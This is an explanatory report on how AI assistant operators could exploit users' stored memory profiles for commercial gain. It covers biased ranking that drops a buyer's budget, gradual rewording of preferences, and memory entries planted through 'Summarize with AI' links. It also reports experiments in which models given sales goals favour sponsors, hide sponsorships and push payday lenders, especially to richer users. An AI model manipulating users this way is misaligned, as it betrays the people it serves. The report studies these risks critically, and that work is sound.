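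In the two-product example, a wary buyer leaves after losing more than €5. Suppose the buyer would accept a loss of €20 to avoid rebuilding the profile elsewhere. The same buyer would then stay unless the loss exceeded €25. Buying C loses them exactly €25, so the operator could recommend C to everybody and earn €8 per buyer without having to predict anything about them.

But a buyer who stays loses something on every purchase, and the trouble of moving comes only once. Someone who expects to make ten purchases should spread that trouble across them, at €2 each, and would leave once the loss per purchase exceeded €7. A profile can therefore hold people who judge each purchase separately or don't notice what they are losing, but it is a poor way to hold anyone who sees a steady loss and plans ahead.

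Users who switch assistants may be able to take their profile with them. It is plain text, so the headphone buyer could paste all six lines into another assistant in a minute. OpenAI lets users export their chat history and data, and its European policy lists the right to transfer personal data to another company. People who donated their data to Dash, Wu and colleagues got copies that included the stored memories.

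Moving a large profile is harder. ChatGPT's visible summary may be incomplete, so copying it may not be enough. The GDPR's right to transfer data covers what a person has provided to a company, so it applies more clearly to a budget they stated than to a guess the software made about their taste. A new assistant could draw many of the same conclusions from the raw chats, if it can process years of them. Moving is therefore tedious but possible, and the €20 above is only a guess at the burden.

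### What could hold an operator back

Reputation should matter a great deal to a company whose product is advice, because an operator caught steering buyers could lose far more than it gained. If exposure would cost €50 in future income per buyer, the extra €1.50 per buyer is worth the risk only while the chance of exposure is below 3%. But profiles lower that chance, because they let the operator give honest advice to wary buyers, who are the most likely to check and complain.

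The public evidence on how users react to ads is mixed. OpenAI reported in March that its ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% expected to become less willing to use personalisation once ads arrived. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted the AI less when told that a product was advertised, even though they had asked for that product. If that finding is right, an operator that labels its sponsored options can lose more trust than one that hides them.

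Subscription income gives the operator another reason to keep people happy. Let V be what the operator expects to earn from a buyer in future if they stay. Recommending C now pays only if

p(8 + V) > 5 + V, or p > (5 + V) / (8 + V).

With V at zero, the threshold is 62.5%, as before. With V at €20, it rises to 89%, so the operator has to be much surer that the buyer will accept C. However large V is, the threshold stays below 100%, so an operator with a good enough profile still gains by steering. ChatGPT shows ads only to users on its free and Go plans, so the restraint is probably weakest for the users who see ads.

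In a model by Ji and colleagues, a single platform chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each plan, and advertising makes the service less useful, for instance by favouring a sponsor's product. When the platform offers both ad-free and partly ad-supported plans, it makes the plans in the middle worse than it would if it sold only subscriptions. Ad-free subscribers then have less reason to switch to a cheaper plan, so the platform can charge them more for the same service. Subscriptions can thus give a company a reason to tolerate poor advice on its cheaper plans. Advertising can still benefit consumers in this model, since some people who see the most ads gain a useful service they would otherwise lack, and a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers than a ban.

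That model has only one platform, so it doesn't cover competition. In the two-product example, an honest rival offers each tolerant buyer €25 more than the steering operator does, but buyers can't see the difference, so it doesn't win them over. They can see how many free messages they get and how capable the model is, and the steering operator has an extra €1.50 per user to spend on those. Even if it spent all of that on its users, they would still be worse off by an average of €11 each. Competition works better on things a company can state publicly and users can check, such as having no ads.

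Portable profiles would weaken two of the premises. Users could leave more easily, and they could put the same question to two assistants with the same profile, which would remove one innocent reason for the answers to differ. But the new operator would also learn from the profile how tolerant the user is. Moving the profile helps the user most if the new operator earns the same whatever the user chooses.

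## Selective recall: choosing which preferences the assistant uses

Suppose a sponsor pays the operator to sell a €180 pair of Brand X headphones, but the buyer's profile contains an €80 limit and a complaint about Brand X. The operator could delete those two lines, but the buyer can open the profile and would see that they were missing. With selective recall, the operator leaves the profile unchanged and chooses which stored preferences reach the model, based on what profits the operator. The model then bases its advice on those preferences.

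### How software picks a few lines from a long profile

Six lines would fit into a model's input without any selection, but real profiles are longer. The 65 people in the study of donated ChatGPT data had about 32 entries each on average, and some systems search whole chat histories. Jia, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Recall Begets Recall*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A fast search collects stored entries that resemble the question.
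2. A slower program, the ranker, scores each of these candidates against the question.
3. The software sorts the candidates by score and passes the top few to the model, usually a fixed number called K.

The model receives only the K highest-ranked entries. In an example from the paper, K is five and a user asks who wrote the books they enjoy. The entry naming one of their favourite authors ranks sixth, behind a self-help title and a travel memoir listed without its author. The answer will leave out that favourite author, even though the profile is correct and nobody meant any harm.

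### Adding a commercial term to the ranking

Suppose the assistant has room for three entries. The sponsored pair is solid, has good noise cancelling and suits classical music. The operator changes the ranking rule to

score = relevance + w × f

where f is +1 for an entry that favours the sponsored pair, −1 for an entry that counts against it and 0 for the dog. The weight w sets how much the sponsor matters. All the figures below are invented, and bold marks the entries that reach the model.

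| Entry | f | w = 0 | w = 0.06 | w = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends at most €80 | −1 | **0.90** | **0.84** | 0.77 |
| Wants noise cancelling | +1 | **0.85** | **0.91** | **0.98** |
| Returned Brand X | −1 | **0.80** | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Likes well-made things | +1 | 0.70 | **0.76** | **0.83** |
| Listens to classical music | +1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | **0.78** |
| Has a dog | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

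The returned pair drops out once "well made" overtakes it:

0.70 + w > 0.80 − w, or w > 0.05.

The budget drops out once classical music overtakes it:

0.65 + w > 0.90 − w, or w > 0.125.

The term raises one entry's score and lowers the other's, so w only has to exceed half the gap between them. A weight of 0.13, about a seventh of the budget's relevance score, is enough to remove the most relevant line in the profile.

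With w at zero, two of the three selected lines rule out the sponsored pair. At 0.06, the complaint is no longer selected but the €80 limit still is, so the model still has a good reason not to recommend a €180 product. At 0.13, the model receives only the lines saying that the buyer wants noise cancelling, likes well-made things and listens to classical music, all of which fit the sponsored pair. The model can then recommend it honestly, with reasons the buyer will recognise as true. The system prompt needs no sales instruction, so somebody who read it would find nothing wrong.

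The result depends heavily on K. When K is 4, the complaint entry still drops out once w passes 0.075, but the budget entry stays until w passes 0.70, when the dog entry ranks above it. Only three entries favour the sponsored pair, so the fourth place has to go to another entry. A longer profile would probably contain more entries that favour the pair. An operator that also sets K can lower it instead of raising w.

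The buyer can defeat the scheme by typing "under €80" into the question, because the limit then reaches the model anyway. A buyer who forgets will still notice the price, and can object and get another suggestion. Selective recall should therefore work best on preferences that people don't think to repeat, such as a complaint from two years ago, and on products whose faults are harder to see than a price.

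### Existing software for weighting memories

Mem0 supplies memory software to companies that build assistants. In July 2026, its documentation page *Criteria Retrieval* explained how these companies could rank memories by their own criteria. A company gave each criterion a weight and a written description, which a language model interpreted. The criteria then applied to every search in the project.

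In the page's example, a user asks why they are feeling happy today. An ordinary search ranks the memory "User is happy today" first, with a score of 0.607. When the company adds criteria for joy, curiosity and sadness, that memory falls to third, behind memories about feeling refreshed on a sunny day and finally having time to draw. A memory of rainy days falls from third to last.

The example isn't commercial, but an operator could presumably have written a criterion such as "supports buying from our partners". A harmless-looking criterion might also help a sponsor. The page suggested ranking negative memories lower in a productivity assistant, and the same criterion could push down a memory such as "returned a Brand X pair because it hurt". By November, the page at the same address covered only reranking by relevance, so Mem0 may have withdrawn the feature, but an operator can do the same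 thing by writing its own ranker.

### Deliberate bias, learned bias and innocent failure

The weight w in the example is deliberate bias: somebody decided to favour the sponsor and wrote that into the ranking rule.

An operator can get the same result without intending to, by training the ranker on sales. If the software tries different selections of preferences and learns to favor those that bring in more money, it will learn to score spending limits lower, because selections without them tend to lead to larger purchases. The code contains no rule against budgets, and the engineers may not know that the ranker has learned one.

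Two papers make this plausible, though neither demonstrates it. *MemRerank* (2026) trains a model to condense a shopper's Amazon purchase history into a short preference memory, and rewards it according to how well a second model ranks products using that memory. The training objective therefore shapes what the system remembers, but that objective is to improve the ranking for the shopper, and the paper does not report a bias towards profit. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales messages that competed for simulated customers. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were told to stay truthful. These models did not select memories.

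Whether training on sales does harm would also depend on how the operator counts sales. If it subtracts refunds, leaving out the complaint about Brand X may lose the operator money, because the buyer could well return the second pair too. The ranker would then learn to keep the complaint. It would not learn this if the operator counted only the initial purchase.

A failure to use a stored preference is innocent when the cause is unrelated to money. The ranker may score a relevant preference too low, or the model may receive the preference but not apply it.

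Replacing the sponsor should help to distinguish deliberate bias, learned bias and innocent failure. Under deliberate bias, the omissions would change as soon as the operator enters the new sponsor. Under learned bias, they might change only after retraining, or never if the ranker has learned only that expensive products pay. Under an innocent failure, they would stay the same. However, an operator may discover that an innocent fault raises its income and decide not to repair it, which is closer to deliberate bias even though nobody wrote code to produce it.

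Leaving out a preference can also be the right choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, written with and without stored memories about them. When the model was told to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When it was told to personalise whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The study used questions where memories substantially changed the answer, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. The results still mean that an operator can often defend leaving out a preference as good service.

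### How often memory systems fail without a commercial goal

Three tests from 2026 measure how memory systems misuse, miss or fail to update what they store. None of them involves a sponsor.

*PersistBench*, the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, has 500 cases. The median failure rates given earlier, 53% for irrelevant memories and 97% for stored beliefs, come from 400 of them. The scoring for these was strict, because a model failed a case if any of its three replies misused a memory. The other 100 cases contain memories that the model should use, and a model failed if it used only some of the relevant ones or none. The median failure rate on these cases was 16.5%, with a range from 2% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 59% for Llama 4 Maverick. The models had the entire profile in their input, so a model can fail to use a preference even when no ranker has removed it.

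The same team then tested a filter that passed on only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0% to 60%, failures caused by irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, while failures to use helpful ones rose from 20% to 97%. Having a separate model choose the memories changed both rates less. Failures caused by irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use helpful ones rose from 19% to 27%. An operator therefore has to accept some errors of one kind or the other, and it could pick whichever threshold earns the most. If that threshold is strict, the operator could truthfully explain that it keeps irrelevant personal details out of the answers.

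*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice that a memory is out of date when the user never says so. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions breaking a leg and later asks for help with the commute. The test has 400 such scenarios, placed in long chat histories, with three questions about each. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one assumes it does, and one is an ordinary request that depends on the new situation.

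The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time. When the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those that took the old fact for granted. Five memory systems built on the smaller GPT-4o mini scored between 5.1% and 17.8%. A prototype by Chao and colleagues, which checks old entries whenever new information arrives, scored 68.0%. For the direct questions, LightMem, the best of the five systems, ranked the outdated information first in 88.2% of cases and the new information first in 5.2%.

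Outdated entries don't consistently help the seller. If the headphone buyer has lost their job, an old €80 limit makes the assistant suggest things they can no longer afford, but if they have had a raise, the same limit loses the sponsor a sale.

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the worked example. It checked whether the entry needed for a correct answer was among the top three. The researchers simulated chat histories for 12 users, with about 52 sessions and 124 questions each, and ran them through six memory systems. Some facts changed over time, some were contradicted by a later false statement, and some preferences held only under certain conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The histories also contained similar facts about other people in the user's life.

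On average across the three types of conflict, the systems ranked the right entry in the top three in 43% to 67% of cases, depending on the system, and answered 28% to 55% of the questions correctly. Most wrong answers occurred because the right entry was not in the top three. Raising K from two to five increased the share of cases in which Letta found the entry from 52% to 73%, but it barely helped Memobase. The systems also had different weaknesses. Mem0 found the right entry in 82% of cases where a preference depended on conditions, but only 20% where a fact had changed.

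These tests are artificial and designed to be difficult, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. But deployed products have similar faults. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026 that ChatGPT's older saved memories tended to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's success rate at taking personal preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3% with successive versions of its memory, so the newest version still failed in more than a quarter of cases.

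### Why a missing preference proves little

An operator accused of hiding the buyer's budget can reply that memory systems often lose information, and the tests support this. In the worked example, the model received exactly the three lines that favour the sponsor. A ranker that picked three of the five relevant lines at random would produce this suspicious-looking selection one time in ten, since there are only ten possible selections. An assistant with a million users and a poor ranker could produce it very often.

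Asking the same question again may not reveal whether a preference was left out by mistake or on purpose. The wording of a model's replies varies, but a ranker that applies a fixed formula to the same profile and question returns the same three lines from the profile each time, so either kind of omission would recur.

Bias would show up across many users and products, with preferences that count against sponsored options left out more often than preferences that favour them. This pattern can also have an innocent cause. A ranker that scores stored preferences by their similarity to "Which headphones should I get?" may well place "wants noise cancelling" above "returned a pair because it hurt", whoever the sponsor is. To rule out that explanation, an investigator would have to test whether the pattern changes when the sponsor does, or obtain the operator's logs of which entries the ranker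 scored and dropped.

### Commercially biased recall in deployed assistants

There appears to be no documented case of an operator choosing which of a user's preferences to recall based on how much revenue they bring in. The closest documented case is the attempt by 31 companies, mentioned earlier, to plant entries in assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts written for this purpose. One told the assistant to remember a financial blog as the go-to source on cryptocurrency, and the most aggressive ones contained whole passages of advertising for it to store. Anyone can add such a button to a website with free software, which its promoters advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

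These companies evidently think it is valuable to be in an assistant's memory. They tried to add entries from outside, and Microsoft reported that the success of such attempts varied between assistants and over time. Selective recall differs in that it leaves entries out and requires control of the ranking.

Operators could therefore bias which preferences the assistant recalls to serve their commercial interests, but there are no known cases. This is only weak evidence that they don't do it, because outsiders cannot see how stored preferences are ranked.

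## Reframing: changing what a stored preference says

In reframing, the operator rewords or reinterprets a stored preference so that it supports options the user's own words would not. The model still receives the buyer's €80 limit, which selective recall would have withheld, but in words that no longer rule out the sponsor's €180 headphones.

A series of rewordings can nearly reverse a stored preference, even when each is a passable paraphrase of the one before. Suppose the buyer once typed "I can't spend more than €80", and the software stored this as "prefers about €80". Months later, it merges that line with another and writes "price-conscious but values quality". When the buyer next asks about headphones, the assistant describes the buyer as "open to investing in quality" and recommends the €180 pair.

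As with selective recall, an operator could reframe preferences on purpose, for example by telling the software that writes the profile to describe budgets as flexible. It could also do so unknowingly, by keeping whichever way of summarising brings in the most money. There appears to be no documented case of either. Researchers have mainly measured how often software changes the meaning of stored text by mistake.

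### Where the meaning shifts

*HaluMem* (2025), a test of memory systems, separately counts the errors software makes when it extracts a memory, updates one and answers a question. The €80 remark changes at roughly the same three points.

The first summary changes "can't" to "prefers", which turns a limit into a wish. GPT-4o's ratings in the study by Dash and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's entries usually stay closer to the source. But a judge could reasonably rate "prefers about €80" as a paraphrase, so these ratings can fail to reflect a small change of wording that matters a lot to a seller.

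The software can also record the assistant's own suggestions as the user's views. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two AI agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored after long conversations. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. If the assistant says that a €150 pair of headphones would last longer and the buyer changes the subject, the profile might record an interest in €150 headphones. Operators can influence what the assistant suggests, so they could easily exploit this error. When a stored proposal had come with a restriction, such as "only for this gift", OpenJarvis kept the restriction in only 4% to 11% of cases.

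The second change happens when the software merges or updates entries. The merged line "Values quality" has a basis in the profile, which also says that the buyer likes well-made things, but it leaves out the budget figure. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested this kind of loss with 20 project requirements scattered through an 88-turn conversation, such as a limit of seven retries where three would be usual. After three rounds of summarising, the model had lost 53% of them and carried on with standard values, giving no sign of being unsure. For a shopper, the standard value might be whatever the assistant recommends to people without a budget, which the operator can influence.

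Repeated rewriting does more damage than a single summary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. The model still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons in one pass, but when it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only about half by the tenth round. One cause was that rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. The study tested lessons about puzzles, not preferences, but rewriting could also remove a condition such as "at most €80" from a stored preference.

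*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same process with an invented diner. "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", and the assistant suggests ghost pepper wings. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewrites can reach T × ε. Checking the memory every N rewrites against an unalterable log of the original remarks would limit the error to about N × ε, provided the check corrects the text. With 50 rewrites and a check every five, the limit falls from 50ε to about 5ε.

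The larger figure is a worst case in which every error goes in the same direction. Accidental errors may partly cancel out, because one rewrite might make the buyer sound richer and another thriftier. A commercial goal would push all the changes in one direction, so even small ones would add up.

A merged line can also affect choices about subjects the user never mentioned. The €80 limit was for headphones, but "price-conscious" describes the user in general. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models stored traits such as cost-consciousness or impatience, then gave them professional tasks where those traits should not matter. The models chose worse settings for their software tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the tasks to provoke this failure, so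 everyday rates are probably lower.

The third change happens in the reply, when the assistant cites the preference to the buyer. It drops "price-conscious" and changes "values quality" to "open to investing in quality". The buyer sees this version and can object, but the phrase is flattering and partly true, and they may not remember what they typed a year ago. If they check the profile, they will find only the milder line about price and quality, because the assistant made the third change while writing its reply.

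### A test for the wording

A simple question can detect most of this: does the stored wording permit an option that the user's own words exclude? If A(u) is the set of options that the user's words allow and A(m) the set that the stored wording allows, an entry fails when some option is in A(m) but not in A(u). For three pairs of headphones, a reasonable reader might answer like this:

| Wording | €79 pair | €95 pair | €180 pair |
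|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't spend more than €80" | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| "Prefers about €80" | Allowed | Arguably allowed | Excluded |
| "Price-conscious but values quality" | Allowed | Allowed | Arguably allowed |
| "Open to investing in quality" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The people judging the wording have to compare each line with the buyer's original remark. If they compared each line only with the one above it, they would see three small concessions and might accept them all. They also shouldn't know which product has a sponsor.

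Lam and colleagues propose an automatic measure instead:

drift = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

Here M is the current memory, K is the log of original remarks, E turns a text into a list of numbers, and sim measures how similar two such lists are. Scoring millions of profiles this way would take little compute. But "at most €80" and "about €80" share nearly all their words and would probably get a low drift score, even though only the first rules out the €95 pair.

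The wording test misses entries that have become too narrow. If "wants noise cancelling" turns into "wants Brand Y's noise cancelling", the stored wording permits nothing new but excludes every rival. Catching this requires also checking whether the entry excludes anything the user's own words allowed. The test also misses changes of emphasis. "Can't go above €80 but would love better sound" still excludes the €180 pair, but it gives the assistant a reason to mention it. And if the buyer has since announced a pay rise and a budget of €200, the entry should be compared with that newer remark.

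As with missing preferences, a failed test doesn't reveal a motive unless the errors change with the sponsor.

### How purchases can seem to confirm the profile

Once the profile contains "price-conscious but values quality", the assistant may recommend a €95 pair of headphones. If the buyer gives in, the software can store the purchase as a new preference, such as "comfortable spending around €100 on headphones". The next recommendation is then based on that preference. Anyone who later compares the profile with the buyer's spending will find that they match.

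The effect is easier to calculate for something people buy often. Suppose a user tells the assistant to keep the weekly groceries to €80. Each week the assistant fills a basket that costs 5% more than the stored figure, the user accepts it, and the software moves the figure halfway towards the amount paid. The figure then grows by 2.5% a week:

80 × 1.025²⁸ ≈ 160

After 28 weeks the budget on record has doubled, although no basket cost more than 5% above it. These numbers are invented, and many people would notice the change in their bank balance before then. The increase also depends on the software counting every purchase as evidence and ignoring items the user removes from the basket.

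Actions often reveal what people want better than words do, and the operator could defend the new figure on those grounds. But a purchase shows only which of the available options somebody took, and here the assistant chose the options.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe a related loop in recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for a feed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they argue that a system trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to change its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. They tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their tastes shifted in certain directions.

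They scored the items that users chose in two ways, by the tastes users had at the time and by the tastes they had started with:

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Aims at long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Aims at long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The unpenalised long-term system did best when judged by users' current tastes, but the choices it led them to make had no value by their original tastes. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but produced choices that suited the original tastes far better. The penalty used two baselines: the users' starting tastes, and the way their tastes would have developed with random recommendations. The second was included because people's tastes also change on their own. Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation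 so that manipulation would benefit the system, so it shows that the incentive can work but not how common it is.

A follow-up, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), generalizes the problem. The usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions scores outcomes by a fixed standard. In the paper's model, the standard depends on what the person currently wants, which the AI's actions can change. The paper finds that existing methods for training AI to serve people's preferences can then reward the AI for questionable influence.

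If an operator grades its assistant on how well recommendations match a stored profile, software that also writes the profile can raise the grade by rewriting it, without changing the person at all. The simulated users at least enjoyed what they got, because their tastes had changed. A buyer who still can't afford more than €80 doesn't benefit from a profile that describes somebody richer. This extension to profiles is an inference, and no experiment appears to have tested the whole process with real shoppers and an assistant's memory.

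### Rewording without a commercial motive

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California San Diego, offers evidence that rewording alone can change what people buy. Six language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, without being told to sell anything. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.4% of cases, or 26.5% according to the university's own article, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* For the product reviews alone, the average works out at 22%.

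In the second part of the study, 70 people recruited through Prolific chose between products from two manufacturers, such as kettles or video doorbells, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. Some of the summaries they read had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. People chose the product about 84% of the time after reading such a summary and 52% of the time after reading the original review. The paper and the university describe this as being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that people were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

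The researchers chose extreme changes for this part, and changes in that direction were rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), which breaks down the results for four of the models, only about 4% of product reviews became positive when summarised. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which if anything should put buyers off. Ordinary summaries therefore don't systematically push people to buy. But an operator that kept whichever wording sold best would be selecting the unusual summaries that do.

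One reviewer pointed out that the study didn't compare the models with human summarisers, who also change the tone of what they summarise, and the researchers agreed that the study can't show whether models or humans are worse. Some of the 26.4% is probably labelling error, since GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' own star ratings for only 92% of a sample of reviews. The models were also small or old by current standards. Still, asking a model for accuracy may not be enough to get it. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B not to alter the sentiment, its rate of changes on product reviews rose from 14.5% to 15.2%.

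The San Diego participants read reworded product descriptions, whereas in most of the €80 example a model reads text about the user. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested 19 persuasion techniques from advertising and communication research on seven models, including GPT-5.4. The way an article presented the products affected how every model ranked them. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a reworded profile would change recommendations too, but neither study tested one.

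### Preferences planted by other companies

Sometimes a company tries to write an entry from scratch, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier. According to Microsoft, the 31 companies behind them came from 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier compares the practice to search-engine optimisation, in which website owners adapt their sites to rank higher in search results. He expects the practice to become big business.

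If the attempt works, the assistant treats the planted text as the user's own preference. A line that calls some shop a trusted source then sits in the profile next to the €80 limit, and both look like things the buyer said. This isn't steering as defined earlier, because the operator earns nothing from it, but an operator could exploit the same weakness.

Recording where each entry came from would help, but a label such as "from a user message" is too crude. The buttons open the assistant with a message already filled in, so the planted instruction arrives as if the user had typed it. A useful record would distinguish what the user typed from what a link or document supplied, what the assistant suggested and what the software inferred. It would also keep the original words and the date.

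Merging can destroy that information. If the software combines the planted line with "likes well-made things" and writes "trusts established audio shops", only one of the new line's two sources is the buyer. Each merged line needs links to everything it draws on. A history of earlier versions helps only if it goes back to the original message. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also recommends keeping complete raw records alongside the summaries.

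Such a record reduces privacy. Someone who deletes a chat about their debts presumably wants the sentence gone, even if it is the only proof that the profile has misquoted them. Users should be able to make that choice, and the software could then also delete the entries that depended on the sentence.

### When an inferred preference is fair

An assistant that stored only exact quotations would be tiresome to use, because people exaggerate, joke and leave things out. A good shop assistant who hears "I can't spend more than €80" may still mention a pair that costs €82. Zhang and colleagues found that raw records often worked better for models than summaries did, but they also accept that such records can't grow forever.

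*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates two steps that profiles often mix: the software first extracts facts that a user has stated, then draws conclusions from them. For example, "spends at most €80 on headphones" is a stated fact, and "price-conscious" is a conclusion. Users seem to care about the difference. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some users were uneasy about what an assistant had inferred about them, such as their location or daily habits, and several wanted to be able to view, edit and delete individual memories.

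A conclusion drawn from what a user said is easier to defend if the profile also keeps the original statement. Adding "price-conscious" does little harm if the €80 limit stays, but a lot if it replaces the limit. The profile should also label "price-conscious" as a conclusion, so that the user's direct statements take priority if they conflict with it.

The software should apply the same standard of evidence in both directions. If one expensive purchase is enough to store "open to investing in quality", then one cheap purchase should be enough to store "happy with basic products". If the software regularly stores the first kind of entry but rarely the second, the operator should explain why, even if every entry is defensible.

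The hardest case is a buyer who sets a limit of €80 and then repeatedly spends €120. The purchases are good evidence that the limit is flexible if the buyer found the products themselves, but much weaker evidence if the assistant recommended all of them, because they may only reflect its earlier advice. The assistant could find out by quoting the original remark with its date and asking whether the limit still applies.

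## Experiments on assistants that are given a sales goal

Researchers have no documented cases of selective recall or reframing for profit to study, so they have acted as the operator themselves. They write a sales goal into an ordinary model's system prompt, then record either what the model recommends or what people choose when they talk to it. These experiments can show what happens when an operator gives such an instruction, but not how often operators do so.

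### Do models follow the goal?

*Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as the booking assistant of a travel website. The system prompt suggested but did not require that the assistant favor flights from a few sponsoring airlines. A user asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

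This was one of seven conflicts between user and company in the study:

| Conflict | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommending a cheap flight or a similar, dearer sponsored one | 18 of 23 models mostly chose the sponsored one |
| Booking the flight a user asked for or bringing up a sponsored one | Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored one: GPT-5.1 in 88% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast in all |
| Describing both flights fairly | No false facts, but Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably in 96% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in at most 4% |
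| Telling the user about the sponsorship | Models left it out 65% of the time on average |
| Telling the user about a drawback, here the higher price | Models left it out 21% of the time on average |
| Solving a maths problem or sending the user to a sponsored study service | All ten models tested solved it, and seven also advertised the service |
| Helping a user in financial trouble when the sponsor is a payday lender | Nine of ten models recommended the lender at least 60% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 at most 1% |

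The models influenced the choice through what they mentioned and how warmly they described it, so they had little need to lie. A fact-checker would not catch this kind of influence.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53.0% of 200. The basic finding therefore holds for a largely different set of models.

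The exact percentages are much less certain, because both teams used another language model to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% and 71%. Their first attempt gave 4.7%, because the classifying model reached its text limit before giving a classification. Comparisons that use the same classifier throughout are more reliable than any single rate.

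The payday loan result needs similar caution because Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, even if the reply warned against it. They counted 958 promotions in 1,000 trials with the open-weight models and 200 in 200 with the OpenAI models. After reading 30 replies by hand, they estimated that this method inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. Even if none of the 30 were miscounted, the error could still be nearly 10%. The promotion rate would remain very high with an error of that size.

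### Does it matter who is asking?

Wu and colleagues also varied the user's apparent wealth by including details in the requests that suggested either a well-paid occupation or a disadvantaged background. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to richer users in 64.1% of trials and to poorer users in 48.6%. When models reasoned before answering, the rate for richer users rose by 17.5 points, while the rate for poorer users fell by 9 points, a change within the margin of error. Results for individual models are less reliable. The gap between richer and poorer users of Gemini 3 Pro is 47 points in the paper's introduction but 57 in its results.

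In the replication, all ten open-weight models favoured the sponsored flight more for richer users, although only three of the gaps were individually statistically significant. Maier and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 Turbo exactly how much money the user had and what commission the website would earn. With a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and to 93% of users with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points, a much smaller effect than that of the user's wealth.

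A profile could easily supply that kind of knowledge. In these tests it mostly protected poorer users, which makes some sense because an extra $700 hurts them more. But richer users got nothing for the extra money either. The pattern resembles the earlier two-product example, in which the operator makes the most money by steering only the buyers who will tolerate it. Here the models treated the two groups differently without being told to.

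Part of the gap could be ordinary personalisation. All the tests comparing richer and poorer users included the sponsorship instruction, so it is unclear whether the models would have suggested the more expensive flight to richer users a little more often without it. This effect is probably small because the two flights were so similar.

Jiang and colleagues compared replies with and without a sales goal. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday scenarios, in areas such as health, insurance and travel. The goal was always to promote the option that the model would not have recommended by itself. The nine open-weight models pushed that option in 13.9% of replies without a goal, 54.1% when the system prompt stated the goal and 69.3% when the prompt also promised the assistant points for success. The three Gemini models pushed it in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies with a stated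 goal. Of the 15 models, 14 followed the goal.

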